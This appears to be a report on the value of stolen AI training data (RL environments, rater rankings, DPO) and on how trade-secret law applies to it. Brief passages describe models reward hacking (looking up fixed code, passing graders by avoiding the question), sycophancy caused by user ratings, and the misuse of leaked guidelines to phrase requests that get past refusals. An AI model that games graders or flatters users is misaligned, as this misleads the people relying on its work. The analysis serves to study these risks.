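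RL makes a model more likely to repeat the steps of its more successful attempts, so it learns nothing from a task if all its attempts get the same score. Barber and Denain's interviewees therefore wanted tasks that a model passes at least 2% or 3% of the time, or at least once in 64 or 128 attempts. A model with a 2% pass rate has about a 73% chance of passing at least once in 64 attempts.

A training environment has to hide the answers from the model, and its grader has to reject work that only looks successful. Models exploit flaws in either safeguard, which researchers call reward hacking. In programming tasks, for example, a model may look up a later version of the code in which a human has fixed the bug. Interviewees named resistance to reward hacking as the most important sign of quality, and one founder said it takes "many many iterations" to achieve.

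Programming environments are the easiest to produce because software can automate most of the process. Kourabi and Patel describe how the SWE-rebench project started with 450,000 proposed changes to public programs on GitHub. A language model worked out how to install each program, and the project kept a change only if at least one test failed before the change and passed after it. That left 21,336 tasks, less than 5% of the original number.

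A rival can repeat this with the same public code, so such tasks are hardly worth stealing. Tasks built from private code are more worth stealing, because rivals don't have the code. Kourabi and Patel believe that companies buy defunct startups partly to turn the startups' code into environments.

### One office task from start to finish

In one APEX-Agents task, the agent must calculate the price-to-earnings ratio of Kenvue (KVUE), a maker of consumer health products. The ratio is the share price divided by annual earnings per share. Under the prompt's instructions, the agent must use the share price implied by a valuation model, take diluted earnings per share from the annual accounts, and round its answer to two decimal places.

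The agent first has to find the right spreadsheet in a world that may contain more than 170 files. The spreadsheet estimates the company's value from its expected cash flows, and the implied price of one share is somewhere in it. The agent then has to open the accounts with the right date and pick out diluted earnings, a figure that allows for shares the company may still have to issue. Then it only has to divide one number by the other and send the reply.

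With invented figures of $24.00 for the share and $0.75 for earnings, the correct reply is 32.00. An agent that instead used a trading price of $18.00 would reply 24.00, which looks just as plausible. Nobody can tell which reply is correct without the files or the answer.

The rubric for such a task can be a single criterion, for example that the reply gives a ratio of 32.00. For each criterion, a judge model receives the criterion, the prompt, the agent's output and a log of what the agent changed. It returns a verdict of met or not met, with a short explanation. Vidgen and colleagues compared 747 of these verdicts with those of human experts and found that 98.5% matched.

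Longer tasks have up to ten criteria, and the average is about four. An agent passes only if it meets them all. For training, the share of criteria met can be more useful than a pass-or-fail result, because it rewards partial progress.

### What a copy would allow

Mercor published these 480 tasks with their files and answers, so nobody needs to steal them. According to its paper *The AI Productivity Index for Agents*, Mercor keeps the full set private so that developers cannot train on it. The environments that laboratories buy have much the same parts, and what a thief could do with a stolen copy depends on which parts it includes.

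| What the thief has | Possible uses | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts | Seeing which skills the laboratory is training | The spreadsheet and the accounts, without which the question has no answer |
| Prompts, files and apps | Letting an agent practise | A reliable way to tell good attempts from bad ones |
| The whole package, with rubrics and answers | RL, testing, new demonstrations, further tasks set in the same world | The vendor's later corrections |

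A rival with the whole package could start training as soon as it had the apps running. It could also keep the successful attempts and use them as demonstrations, as laboratories already do. A recorded attempt that ends in the expert's answer of 32.00 shows how to find the spreadsheet, which the answer alone does not. Barber and Denain estimate that one copied application can support hundreds of tasks, so a buyer or a thief can keep adding tasks to it.

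A thief with only the prompts would have to create files and apps to match them. A thief who also had the files and apps, but not the answers, could pay experts to solve the tasks. The experts who retested the APEX-Agents tasks averaged 1.37 hours per task. At $150 an hour, that is about $205 a task, or roughly $99,000 for all 480. The experts would still have to write the rubrics and check that agents couldn't pass them without doing the work.

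Another model could supply the answers more cheaply, but only if it is good enough. In the talk, Foody says that a model trying to improve itself might get half of the criteria for its own mistakes right and half wrong, which is too unreliable to train on. But he says a weaker model can learn from tasks created by a stronger one. A thief whose own model is well behind the frontier can therefore manage with an incomplete copy better than a leading laboratory could.

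Prompts are worth more when they contain everything needed to solve the problem. *SUPERNOVA* (2026) points out that SFT typically needs complete worked solutions, while RL on problems with checkable answers needs only the final answer. Someone who steals a collection of mathematics problems can have a strong model solve them and use the solutions for either kind of training. A rival may also be able to recover some such prompts from a model trained on them.

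Mercor's own results suggest how much the complete package can improve a model. Foody reports that GLM 4.7, a Chinese model with public parameters, raised its corporate law score from 4.7% to 26.6% after training on 1,800 tasks with about $500,000 of computing. The training tasks were of the same kind as the test, which favours a large gain, and Mercor sells such tasks. He says the model also improved on two other collections of professional work.

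Barber and Denain's interviewees report prices of $200 to $2,000 a task, so 1,800 tasks would cost between $360,000 and $3.6 million. At the upper end, the data would cost seven times as much as the computing, so someone who stole it would avoid most of the combined cost.

### Prices and pay

The published prices are rough, and some are based on answers from very few people. Barber and Denain spoke with nine contributors and received written answers from nine others. The 18 worked at environment companies, newer laboratories and frontier laboratories.

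| Product | Price | Who gave the figure |
|---|---|---|
| Copy of a website | about $20,000 | Kourabi and Patel |
| High-quality copy of a complex product such as Slack | about $300,000 | one of Barber and Denain's interviewees |
| One task | $200 to $2,000, very rarely $20,000 | several interviewees |
| One task from Mercor | $50 to $10,000 | Foody |
| Typical contract | six or seven figures a quarter | interviewees |
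| Exclusive rights | four to five times the non-exclusive price | two founders, independently |

Expert time makes up much of the cost. Foody gives the example of a task that takes ten hours at $150 an hour, which costs Mercor $1,500 before its margin. The hourly rate may be above average. The Information's *Mercor’s Fast Growth Relies on Biggest AI Companies, Documents Show* reports that Mercor had gross revenue of $614 million in the first half of 2026, 70% more than in all of 2025. *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年*, a Chinese-language summary of that report by 茄子 (2026), adds that Mercor pays about two thirds of its revenue to contractors.

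Two thirds of $614 million is about $410 million. Foody says in the talk that experts worked 2.5 million hours in the second quarter. If between 50% and 60% of the half-year's payments fell in that quarter, the average payment was roughly $80 to $100 an hour.

Foody says some frontier laboratories might buy 50,000 tasks a month. At $2,000 each, one such customer would pay $100 million a month, about as much as Mercor's average monthly revenue from all its customers. Most tasks must therefore cost much less, or orders that large must be rare.

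Mercor depends on a few buyers. About 91% of the half-year's revenue came from companies that build foundation models, the large general-purpose models underlying most AI products. Mercor told investors that its top customers include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, so one vendor holds work for several competitors. *Mercor eyes a $20bn valuation and buys Deeptune* (Dina, 2026) reports that Mercor lost its work for Meta because of a data breach in the spring. Mercor still raised $750 million in November 2026, at a valuation of $20 billion.

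Even large data budgets are small next to what laboratories spend on computing. Barber and Denain cite reports that Anthropic had discussed spending over $1 billion on environments in a year, and a projection of about $19 billion for OpenAI's research computing in 2026. Mechanize's *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute* makes a similar comparison for a single task, assuming 64 attempts of 500,000 tokens each at $15 per million tokens, or $480. If the laboratory uses the task in five training runs, the total is $2,400, more than most tasks cost to buy. Mechanize sells environments and wants customers to pay for good ones, but the same arithmetic applies to a thief, who would also waste computing on stolen tasks with faulty graders.

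The exclusivity premium may largely reflect how many customers a vendor expects. If a copy of Slack costs $300,000 when the vendor can also sell it to others, an exclusive copy would cost $1.2 million to $1.5 million, about what the vendor would earn by selling the same copy to four or five laboratories.

Laboratories guard what they buy in other ways. Kourabi and Patel report that several mostly stopped using Scale AI after its deal with Meta, because they did not want Meta to see which data they wanted most. Mercor has separate teams for critical customers, each building data for only one customer.

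Much other data is for sale to anyone. Mercor offers more than 50,000 ready-made tasks in over 30 fields, and Foody says newer laboratories tend to choose such products because it makes no sense for ten companies to build the same thing. American vendors reportedly sell to Chinese laboratories as well. Instead of stealing data, a rival can often buy something similar for a fraction of the exclusive price. Stolen data is worth most when the original buyer paid to keep others from getting anything like it.

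### How long a stolen set stays useful

Practice tasks quickly become too easy for models. In January 2026, the best agent passed 24.0% of the APEX-Agents tasks. By 9 June, the best score was 49.6%, according to Mercor's *Claude Fable 5 tops APEX-SWE with a 20-point lead* (2026). In September, Mercor (2026) reported 68.6% on a revised version, and a later leaderboard in Mercor's *APEX newsletter* shows Gemini 4 Argon at 82.4%. The revision makes exact comparison with the earlier scores difficult, but the trend is clearly upward. One of Barber and Denain's interviewees said a developer might drop a task once the model passes it about 70% of the time. By that rule, a frontier laboratory would now have little use for most of the tasks that were difficult in January.

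Tasks that a leading laboratory has retired may still be very useful to a thief, because they can be at the right level of difficulty for a competitor a year behind. In the January test, the two models with public parameters passed less than 5% of the tasks. How long stolen tasks remain useful depends on the thief's model.

The leading laboratories are ordering different training material. Foody says that agents mostly don't yet train on work that takes a person more than ten hours, and he expects tasks of 100 or even 1,000 hours. He also expects environments with simulated colleagues, because most people spend much of their working time dealing with others and few tests measure how well models do that. Material stolen this year would help a rival catch up with this year's models but would contain little of what the owner needs next.

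AI-written material is also replacing some of the human work. RL reduces the need for demonstrations, since the model produces its own attempts and learns from the scores. Yu and colleagues cite an experiment in which reasoning paraphrased by a language model, some of it with errors, could outperform human-constructed examples. Mercor spends three times as much on running AI models as on employee salaries, not counting contractor pay. Experts use the models to fill simulated offices with documents.

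Companies have begun to generate rubrics too. Kourabi and Patel see considerable promise in this approach, although laboratories still mainly buy rubrics written by people. Foody argues that people will still be needed wherever a task has to measure something the best model can't yet do. He has an obvious interest in saying so, but the argument is sound for tasks that have no independent check. The argument applies much less to cyber defence, where he agrees that an attacking agent and a defending agent can test each other.

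The human-written part of a dataset keeps its value to a thief longest in work that no available model can grade. Even there, a laboratory behind the frontier can use a stronger model to write tasks or answers instead. The leading laboratories have no stronger model to use, so they would find expert work the hardest to replace.

Copying apps may also be getting easier, since models can now write much of the software. But one researcher told Barber and Denain that many vendors let a model write "a buggy website which isn't useful". Mercor apparently thought good copies were worth buying, because in July 2026 it acquired Deeptune, which had recreated hundreds of business applications over two years. *Mercor buys Deeptune to build training environments for AI agents* (Riley, 2026) quotes Foody's explanation that environments had become the constraint on training.

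Finally, the thief doesn't get the vendor's skill in quality control. The thief benefits from every error that reviewers caught before the theft, but can't ask the vendor to fix the errors that remain. Mercor runs a model ten times on a task, scores all ten attempts, and has people and software check whether the scores make sense. When the checks turn up a fault, someone has to know whether to change the prompt, the files or the rubric.

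Dagher quotes Auriel Wright, a former RL researcher at Google, who warned vendors that broken environments make models worse. APEX-Agents had this kind of fault even after all its reviews, because its graders could reward noncommittal answers. Mercor fixed this in its September release. Anyone still training an agent on a copy of the January files would teach it that it can sometimes pass by avoiding the question.

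## Preference rankings

Many requests to an assistant, such as one for advice or a short story, have no correct answer, so laboratories have raters compare answers. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues note in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) that such comparisons are often easier to collect than expert demonstrations, because a rater can recognise a good answer without being able to write one.

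### From one choice to a trained assistant

Suppose a user asks a chatbot whether to open a cat café in a village of 400 people, and the laboratory has its model write two answers. Answer A calls the plan wonderful. Answer B is friendly but points out that the village has too few customers.

A rater compares the answers under written guidelines. *Inside 'Project Lily'* (Cox, 2026) describes leaked documents on how OpenAI's contractors do this. They read a real user's prompt, summarise what they think the user wants, then rate and critique a set of ChatGPT's answers. One aim of the project is to make ChatGPT flatter users less, so a rater on it would presumably choose answer B. Microsoft's raters see a user's photo with two edited versions and pick the better edit, according to *Microsoft Copilot Prompts Are Read by Human Contractors* (Bot Mutiny, 2026), a summary of another leak.

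The laboratory then fits a reward model, often a copy of the assistant altered to produce one number instead of text. Most developers use the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 that turns two scores into the probability that one answer wins:

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \sigma(r_A - r_B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

Here $r_A$ and $r_B$ are the scores, and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Equal scores give 0.5, a gap of 1 gives 0.73, and a gap of 3 gives 0.95.

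As in SFT, the loss is the negative logarithm of a probability, in this case the probability that the formula gave to the rater's choice. Suppose the reward model at first scores answer A one point above answer B. The rater chose B, which the formula gave only a 27% chance, so the loss is −ln 0.27, or 1.31. If the rater had chosen A, the loss would have been −ln 0.73, or 0.31. Training lowers A's score and raises B's, pushing the scores 2.7 times as hard as it would have if the rater had chosen A. After thousands of such comparisons, the reward model can give lower scores to flattering answers that no rater has seen.

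The formula uses only the difference between the scores, so adding the same amount to both doesn't change the result. *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling* (2026) points out that a score of 0.8 therefore may not mean the same thing for different prompts.

In the last step, the assistant writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning makes high-scoring answers more likely. An assistant trained only for a high score could drift into odd text that the reward model scores highly. Developers therefore subtract a penalty, equal to a constant β times the natural logarithm of how many times more likely the answer has become since this step began. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) uses a β of 0.05, so an answer that has become 100 times as likely loses 0.23 points.

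To derive direct preference optimisation (DPO), which needs no separate reward model, Rafailov and colleagues start from a known result about the assistant that best balances reward against penalty. It gives each answer a probability proportional to its original probability multiplied by $e^{r/\beta}$. Turned round, this means that an answer's reward equals β times the logarithm of its new probability divided by its original one, plus a term that is the same for every answer to that prompt. The common term cancels when the Bradley–Terry formula subtracts one reward from the other. If the rater chose B, what remains is

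$$\text{loss} = -\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(B)}{\pi_0(B)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(A)}{\pi_0(A)}\right)$$

where π is an answer's probability under the assistant in training and π₀ its probability under a frozen copy from before training. At the start both ratios are 1 and the loss is 0.69. If β is 0.1 and training makes B twice as likely and A half as likely, the loss falls to 0.63.

DPO makes stolen rankings about as easy to use as stolen demonstrations, with little loss in quality compared with using a separate reward model. In Malik and colleagues' tests, DPO raised an assistant's average score from 54.1 to 60.3, while the best of 17 reward-model runs reached 60.7.

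### How much information a ranking holds

A choice between two answers carries at most one bit of information, so the 378,000 choices in OLMo 2's preference data would fit in about 47 kilobytes. The prompts and answers take up an estimated 4 gigabytes, about 85,000 times as much. Many choices carry less than one bit because they are partly predictable. If a reward model gives one answer a 73% chance of winning, the rater's choice adds 0.84 bits on average. At 95%, it adds only 0.29 bits.

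The choices made by a laboratory's raters are useless without the texts they compared. A thief who had only the texts could have another model choose among them, though its choices might differ from the raters'.

Human raters often record more than which answer they prefer. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes an open collection of 40,476 comparisons that Nvidia commissioned. Three to five raters judged each pair of answers, marking on a six-point scale which was better and by how much, and gave a reason in one or two sentences. An average record has about 2,600 characters of conversation and two answers of about 1,700 characters each. The whole collection is therefore roughly 244 megabytes, which would take two seconds to copy at 1 gigabit per second. The final verdicts would fit in 14 kilobytes. The reasons probably take up about 20 megabytes, and they may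 be more useful than the verdicts because they explain what the raters objected to.

Much of a ranking's meaning depends on the guidelines given to the raters. Nvidia asked raters of computer code to consider whether it worked, had enough comments and followed the usual style. Wang and colleagues then trained a reward model on the code comparisons alone and tested it on pairs of programs, one correct and one not. It picked the correct program only 54.8% of the time, barely better than guessing. A reward model trained on the whole collection scored 71.4%. The team attributes the lower score to the test counting only correctness, while the raters had applied a broader standard. Someone who stole such rankings without the guidelines could easily mistake them for judgements of which program works.

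Some of the choices raters make are mostly noise. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) argues that raters' answers often represent no genuine preference, especially on complex questions about values. According to *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026), most major RLHF papers don't report how well raters agreed. Wang and colleagues report high agreement (0.89, where 1 is perfect), but only after keeping the three most similar ratings of each pair and dropping pairs on which even those differed widely. A thief who took the raw ratings would have to repeat that cleaning.

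### Whether rankings help another model

Laboratories often collect rankings of their own models' answers. Researchers call preference data on-policy if the answers come from the model in training or a recent version of it, and off-policy if they come from another model. Nearly all the preference data a rival could steal would be off-policy for the rival's model.

This should matter in theory, because DPO's ideal assistant multiplies the original probability of each answer, so an answer with a probability of zero stays at zero. *P²-DPO* (2026) concludes that a model learns very little from answers it would never have written. Real models rarely give an answer a probability of exactly zero, however, so experiments are needed to measure the loss.

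The best evidence that human rankings transfer to other models comes from Nvidia's collection. Its answers came from 17 models that were popular in August 2024, made by Nvidia, Google, Mistral, Microsoft, IBM and Snowflake. Wang and colleagues used the English rankings to fit a reward model on Llama 3.3 70B, then trained Llama 3.3 against it. Llama 3.3 is a later model from Meta, whose models supplied none of the answers. Its score on Arena Hard, a set of 500 difficult requests, rose from 62.4 to 87.0. That probably overstates the improvement, because the reward model tended to favour long answers. A reward model much less affected by length, fitted on the multilingual rankings, raised the score only to 69.8.

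Preference rankings made by AI also transfer to other models. Ai2 built a preference set for its smallest OLMo 2 model by having a language model judge answers from several others. In *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026) used this set to train six models from Alibaba, Google, Cohere and Mistral, and all six improved on average.

A finished reward model transfers less well than the rankings used to train it. Malik and colleagues trained Tülu 3, an open assistant from Ai2, against reward models built on different models and fitted to different rankings. They also tested how well each reward model could pick the best of 16 answers. The two columns of scores average different tests, so they are not comparable.

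| Reward model built on | Rankings | Tülu 3 after training (54.1 before) | Best of 16 answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 | Tülu | 59.5 to 60.7 | 48.0 to 53.6 |
| Tülu 3 | Skywork | 57.0 to 58.5 | 49.2 to 50.0 |
| Llama 3.1 Instruct | Tülu | 56.4 | 54.7 |
| Llama 3.1 Instruct | both | 54.5 to 55.8 | 55.7 to 56.4 |

With the same Tülu rankings, a reward model built on Llama 3.1 Instruct gave less than half the gain of one built on Tülu 3, even though both descend from the same pretrained Llama model. A reward model stolen from an unrelated laboratory could well do worse. But the reward models built on Llama 3.1 Instruct were the best at picking one answer out of 16, so a thief could still use a stolen reward model to filter training data or choose among finished answers.

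*CroCo* (Zhang, Basirat and Elliott, 2026) compared on-policy and off-policy data directly. EuroLLM-9B, a European language model, was trained on pairs of its own answers and then on pairs from a smaller model, with a reward model ranking both. The largest gain in any language was 3.6 points with its own answers and 1.7 with the smaller model's, which also produced many flat or slightly negative results. The average gains differed less. When EuroLLM trained on seven languages together, it gained about 0.4 points from its own answers and 0.2 from the smaller model's. The smaller model also wrote worse answers, which may explain part of the difference.

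Rankings made for an older model can remain useful for its successor. When Ettinger and colleagues built the preference data for Olmo 3, they first repeated the OLMo 2 procedure, using better models to write the answers. The new rankings worked no better than the old ones, probably because both answers in each pair were now good, leaving little contrast to learn from. Pairs with a clearer difference in quality worked much better. A frontier laboratory's latest rankings may therefore be less useful to a thief than expected if they mostly compare two very good answers.

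A rival with stolen rankings would probably do best to use them to train a new reward model from its own base model, then score its own model's answers with it. This would let the rival train on-policy even though the stolen rankings are off-policy. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) describes a version for DPO that needs less compute, in which a developer generates one batch of answers from its own model before training and mixes them with an existing preference set.

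### What a leak would reveal

Like an order for demonstrations, guidelines for raters show which faults a laboratory is trying to correct. The documents Cox saw show contractors training ChatGPT to stop describing itself in human terms and to be less sycophantic. Plaintiffs in several lawsuits claim that sycophancy in an earlier model, GPT-4o, contributed to suicides. Such documents could help those plaintiffs as well as OpenAI's competitors. The guidelines also show what tone a laboratory wants, which in OpenAI's case is "clear, natural and appropriately warm".

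*From Weights to Words* (2026) is about describing in ordinary language what a preference model has learned, and it builds on earlier work by Movva and colleagues on readable descriptions of preference data. Someone with enough stolen rankings might therefore be able to work out roughly what the raters had been told, even without the guidelines.

The most sensitive instructions to raters are probably those on refusals and politics. Malik and colleagues left several contested kinds of request out of their published safety test, including subjective questions and requests that treat the model as a person. A laboratory can't avoid such requests when it trains an assistant. Its raters need to know whether to prefer an answer that takes a side on abortion or one that declines to, and either rule would anger many people if it leaked.

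The public has a strong interest in these guidelines because more than 900 million people use ChatGPT. ABC News' *AI chatbots at risk of spreading govt restrictions on online speech* (2026) reports a study in which major models were likely to refuse to criticise restrictive leaders. Outsiders can count such refusals, but they can much less easily tell whether a company ordered them, its raters were cautious, or the model learned to refuse from its pretraining text. The guidelines could show whether the company ordered the refusals.

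Stolen guidelines and rankings could also help people misuse a model. If the guidelines include borderline examples, they can show someone how to phrase a request for dangerous information so that the model will answer. The rankings can be worse, because a comparison used to train a model to refuse may include the harmful answer that the rater rejected. To get such answers for their test, Malik and colleagues used deliberately unsafe models and simple tricks to bypass safeguards, and they took care that the answers contained no real personal details. A laboratory's private collection may contain working instructions for something dangerous.

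A thief could also swap the preferred and rejected answers and train a model to behave badly. Malik and colleagues tested reversed rankings on general tasks, and Tülu 3's score fell from 54.1 to as low as 38.0. Zhang and colleagues warn that someone could use their method with harmful preferences. Publicly available safety data and open models already make it possible to train a model this way, so the harmful answers in a stolen dataset are probably the greater danger.

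Ranking records also contain users' private information. Cox reports that OpenAI's raters see real conversations without usernames, sometimes with a summary of what ChatGPT remembers about the user, including where the user may live. OpenAI filters out personal details but acknowledges that the filter misses some. Bot Mutiny quotes a Microsoft contractor who said that faces in users' photos are always uncensored. Anyone who stole these records would have private material from people, most of whom did not know that a rater might see it.

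The public interest is therefore a reason to publish the general rules, but not the rankings or the borderline examples. Nvidia published both its guidelines and its rankings, but publication was easier for Nvidia because it had filtered out unsafe material and had no product policy to conceal.

### Substitutes for secret rankings

Open human rankings are the closest substitute for proprietary ones. Nvidia's collection, which companies may use commercially, came from more than 6,400 raters in 77 countries, including people with science degrees and professional programmers. *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025) compares five other widely used open sets. Open reward models were already strong in mid-2025. An 8-billion-parameter model from the Chinese company Skywork scored 84.1 on Malik and colleagues' test, ahead of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro (79.5) and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 (76.5). Google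 and Anthropic have since released much stronger models.

AI-generated ratings, like those GPT-4o gave for OLMo 2, are much cheaper. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a review of the field, says that many systems still keep some human supervision because an AI judge can be biased or overconfident. GPT-4, for example, tends to prefer its own answers. Wang and colleagues add that OpenAI's terms can limit commercial use of its models' ratings. *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback* (2026) corrects some of the bias by combining a large set of AI ratings with a smaller set of human ones, and gets better results than simply mixing the two. A rival might therefore need to steal or buy only a small human set.

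Some developers build preference pairs without a judge. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025) tested a rule in which the answer from the larger of two related models always counts as the better one. Pairs from two small Qwen models, with 3 billion and 1.5 billion parameters, improved the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 slightly more (0.2 points) than Ai2's own preference data did.

Curci and colleagues got much worse results from the same rule. Ai2's original set, with answers from many models and an AI judge, raised the smallest OLMo 2 model's average score from 38.8 to 43.6. Data from single pairs of models lowered it slightly on average. Curci and colleagues attribute this to differences in how the two models write. If the larger one uses headings in 90% of its answers and the smaller one in 30%, a guess based only on headings is right 80% of the time, so the model in training can learn to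 add headings instead of giving better answers. For one pair of models, a simple program could use formatting to separate the preferred answers from the rejected ones perfectly. Drawing answers from nine models helped three of the four models tested, but less than the judged data did.

Human rankings of two answers from the same model mostly avoid this problem, because both answers tend to have the same habits. But AI also produced the judged data in these experiments, so the experiments show the value of varied answers and a competent judge rather than the value of human raters.

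A company with a popular assistant can also collect ratings from its users by recording when they press a thumbs-up button or ask for a second answer. On Chatbot Arena, a public comparison site, visitors ask a question, see answers from two unnamed models and vote for one. The site has published some of these votes. Users who rate answers in these ways have no guidelines and may reward flattery or attractive formatting. OpenAI concluded in 2025 that adding users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to GPT-4o's training had probably helped make it sycophantic. User ratings reflect what people like at first sight, and the paid raters in Cox's report were working to correct some of the results.

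### The value of human rankings in 2026

The leading laboratories still think human judgement is worth paying for. Cox reported in September 2026 that OpenAI was hiring hundreds of contractors to read and rate conversations, and Anthropic confirmed that it also uses human review. A week later, Cox (2026) reported in *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* that several OpenAI contractors had lost their jobs for having AI do the work. OpenAI presumably wanted judgements that its models couldn't supply. The firings also suggest that AI produced some of the rankings in supposedly human datasets.

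A secret collection of human rankings probably gives the developer of a general-purpose assistant little advantage now. A rival can combine Nvidia's collection with AI ratings of its own model's answers, and the measured gains are large. No public experiment compares a frontier laboratory's private rankings with these substitutes, so the size of any remaining advantage is unknown.

The advantage of human rankings over AI ones is likely to be greatest in specialist work, where an AI judge may miss a mistake that a doctor or lawyer would notice. Experts' rankings should also be useful to a rival. Rankings that correct a particular model's current faults, such as ChatGPT's flattery, may be just as valuable to their owner but are worth less to a thief whose model has different faults.

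A rival might gain more from stealing the guidelines for ranking answers than from stealing the rankings themselves. It can give the guidelines to a language model and have it judge fresh answers from the rival's own assistant. These rankings would be on-policy, and the rival could make new ones whenever its model changed. Guidelines for writing demonstrations are of limited use without experts to write the answers.

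## When a dataset counts as a trade secret

A laboratory's confidential corpora, rankings and guidelines are trade secrets only if they pass a legal test. A rival that obtains them breaks trade-secret law only if it acquired or used them in a forbidden way. Courts have decided very little about training data, so the best available approach for most datasets is to apply the wording of the law to the facts.

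### The US test

In the United States, the owner of a trade secret can sue in federal court under the Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 (DTSA). The United States Code defines "trade secret" in *§1839. Definitions* (2021).

Almost any business or technical information can qualify as a trade secret. The definition includes compilations, formulas, methods and procedures. It covers intangible information as well as files, so a data recipe that exists only in an engineer's head can qualify.

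The owner must have taken reasonable measures to keep the information secret. The statute doesn't list them, but companies describe their own when they sue. xAI's *Complaint* (2025), filed by Elon Musk's AI company against a former engineer, mentions background checks, security training, encrypted laptops and software that detects people copying data out of the company. Employees also sign a confidentiality agreement when they join and certify when they leave that they have returned everything. Reasonable measures need not be perfect, so a theft doesn't by itself show that they were inadequate.

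The information must also have independent economic value that comes from others not knowing it. Dolma 3 is good training data but fails this element, because anyone can download it and so having it gives nobody an advantage. The value can be actual or potential, so data that hasn't yet been used to train a model can qualify. Records of failed experiments probably qualify too, since a rival who has them can avoid repeating the failures.

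Until 2016, this element required that the information not be generally known to "the public", but Congress then replaced that phrase with a reference to another person who could obtain economic value from the information. A filtering method that every large laboratory uses is therefore not a trade secret, even if few people outside those laboratories have heard of it.

Finally, others must not be able to readily ascertain the information by proper means. The statute doesn't define "readily". The obvious measures are the time and money a rival would need to rebuild the dataset, which vary greatly by type of data.

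### Misappropriation and the lawful routes

A person misappropriates a trade secret by acquiring it when they know, or have reason to know, that it was obtained by improper means. Disclosing or using it without consent is also misappropriation if the person obtained it improperly, owed a duty to keep it secret, or had reason to know that it came from someone who had obtained it improperly or owed such a duty. Improper means include theft, bribery, misrepresentation, electronic espionage and persuading someone to break a duty of secrecy. They exclude reverse engineering and independent derivation. The table applies these rules to some ways a rival might obtain training data.

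| What happens | Probable position under the DTSA |
|---|---|
| A rival crawls the same public pages, runs its own experiments and arrives at a similar corpus | Lawful, because the rival derived it independently |
| A rival studies a chatbot's answers to work out what its raters were told to prefer | Generally lawful as reverse engineering, though the terms of use may forbid it |
| An engineer copies preference rankings to a personal account before resigning | Misappropriation by the engineer |
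| The engineer's new employer trains on the rankings, knowing where they came from | Misappropriation by the employer as well |
| A laboratory buys a dataset in good faith and later learns that it was stolen | Lawful at first, but further use of the data after that is misappropriation |
| A laboratory finds a dataset that its owner left in an open online folder by mistake | Depends on when the laboratory had reason to know that it was a secret exposed by accident |

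In the last case, liability under the statute depends on whether the finder had reason to know before a "material change" in its position. A laboratory that had already trained a large model on the files could argue that its position had changed. For the good-faith buyer, it is harder to determine whether running a model trained before the warning counts as further use of the data. Whether distillation is misappropriation is also disputed.

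The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2016/943* (2016), which member states had to write into their own laws, sets a similar test. The information must be secret and have commercial value because it is secret, and its holder must have taken reasonable steps to keep it secret. Independent discovery is lawful. So is studying or testing a product on public sale, unless a contract forbids it.

The directive is clearer than the DTSA on two points that matter for data. Information can be secret "in the precise configuration and assembly of its components", even if people in the field know each component. Selling a product that benefits significantly from a secret also counts as unlawful use if the seller knew, or should have known, that the secret was being used unlawfully. A model trained on stolen data could be such a product.

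### Applying the test to each kind of data

A collection of public web pages can qualify as a compilation trade secret, where the secret is the owner's selection of pages. This protection is narrow, because someone who copies 10,000 pages from a corpus of billions has taken mostly public text and learned little about how the owner chose it.

A trade secret claim over a corpus is stronger the more work it took to build the corpus from the public web. If a company ran DCLM's published classifier over Common Crawl's published snapshots, a rival could get much the same result by running the same programs. Microsoft AI would have a stronger claim, since it uses its own crawl, extractors written for particular sites and suppliers bound by confidentiality terms. The totals and methods it has published are no longer secret, but the proportions of the hundreds of sources that make up those totals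 may still be secret.

To claim trade secret protection, a laboratory that hides its list of sources mainly to avoid lawsuits has to explain what economic value the secrecy creates. It could argue that a publisher would gain from learning the list, since the legal definition of a trade secret isn't limited to information that competitors could use, but a judge may be reluctant to protect the value of concealing possible infringement. The DTSA also defines an owner as someone with "rightful" title to the secret or a licence in it, so a defendant accused of stealing a corpus that contains pirated books would probably contest the laboratory's ownership.

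Demonstrations and training environments fit the definition best. Experts wrote them for the laboratory, they have never been public, and their market prices show their value. A vendor can sell the same environment to several laboratories without losing the secret if each buyer agrees to keep it confidential. But publication ends the secret, so Mercor has no trade secret in the 480 APEX-Agents tasks it released, though it may have one in similar tasks that it kept private.

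Rankings and labels also qualify in principle, even though each choice holds at most one bit of information, because trade-secret law doesn't require the originality that copyright does. Economic value is harder to prove, because a defendant could point to Nvidia's free collection and to AI ratings as substitutes. The owner would have a stronger case if the rankings covered something the substitutes lack, such as doctors' judgements of medical answers.

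Recipes fit the words "formulas", "methods" and "processes" in the definition. A mixture table based on several thousand trial models is valuable and hard for outsiders to work out exactly. But every laboratory runs such experiments, so a defendant can plausibly say that it found the same filter setting independently. Recipes are also difficult to separate from an engineer's skill. An engineer who leaves may remember that repetitive science text harmed a large model and avoid it at the next company without consulting any file. The directive excludes the experience and skills that employees gain in the normal course of their work. US courts make a similar distinction, and people can argue for years about whether a remembered result is a trade secret or part of an engineer's skill.

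Rubrics and guidelines for raters are probably worth protecting, but a laboratory may struggle to show that it took reasonable measures to keep them secret. It has to give them to large numbers of contractors, often through a vendor, and several such documents have reached journalists. A court would ask whether the contractors had signed confidentiality agreements and whether each could see only the guidelines for their own project. Once a news site prints the guidelines, the printed part is generally known. The laboratory can still pursue the person who leaked them, but it can't make that part secret again.

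### What copyright and contract add

Copyright protects the wording of a demonstration, a rubric or an invented email in a training environment, as long as a person wrote it and the laboratory or vendor obtained the rights from that person. Unlike trade secret protection, copyright doesn't require the owner to show secrecy, and it lasts after the text becomes public. But US law requires a human author, so copyright doesn't stop a thief from copying purely synthetic examples.

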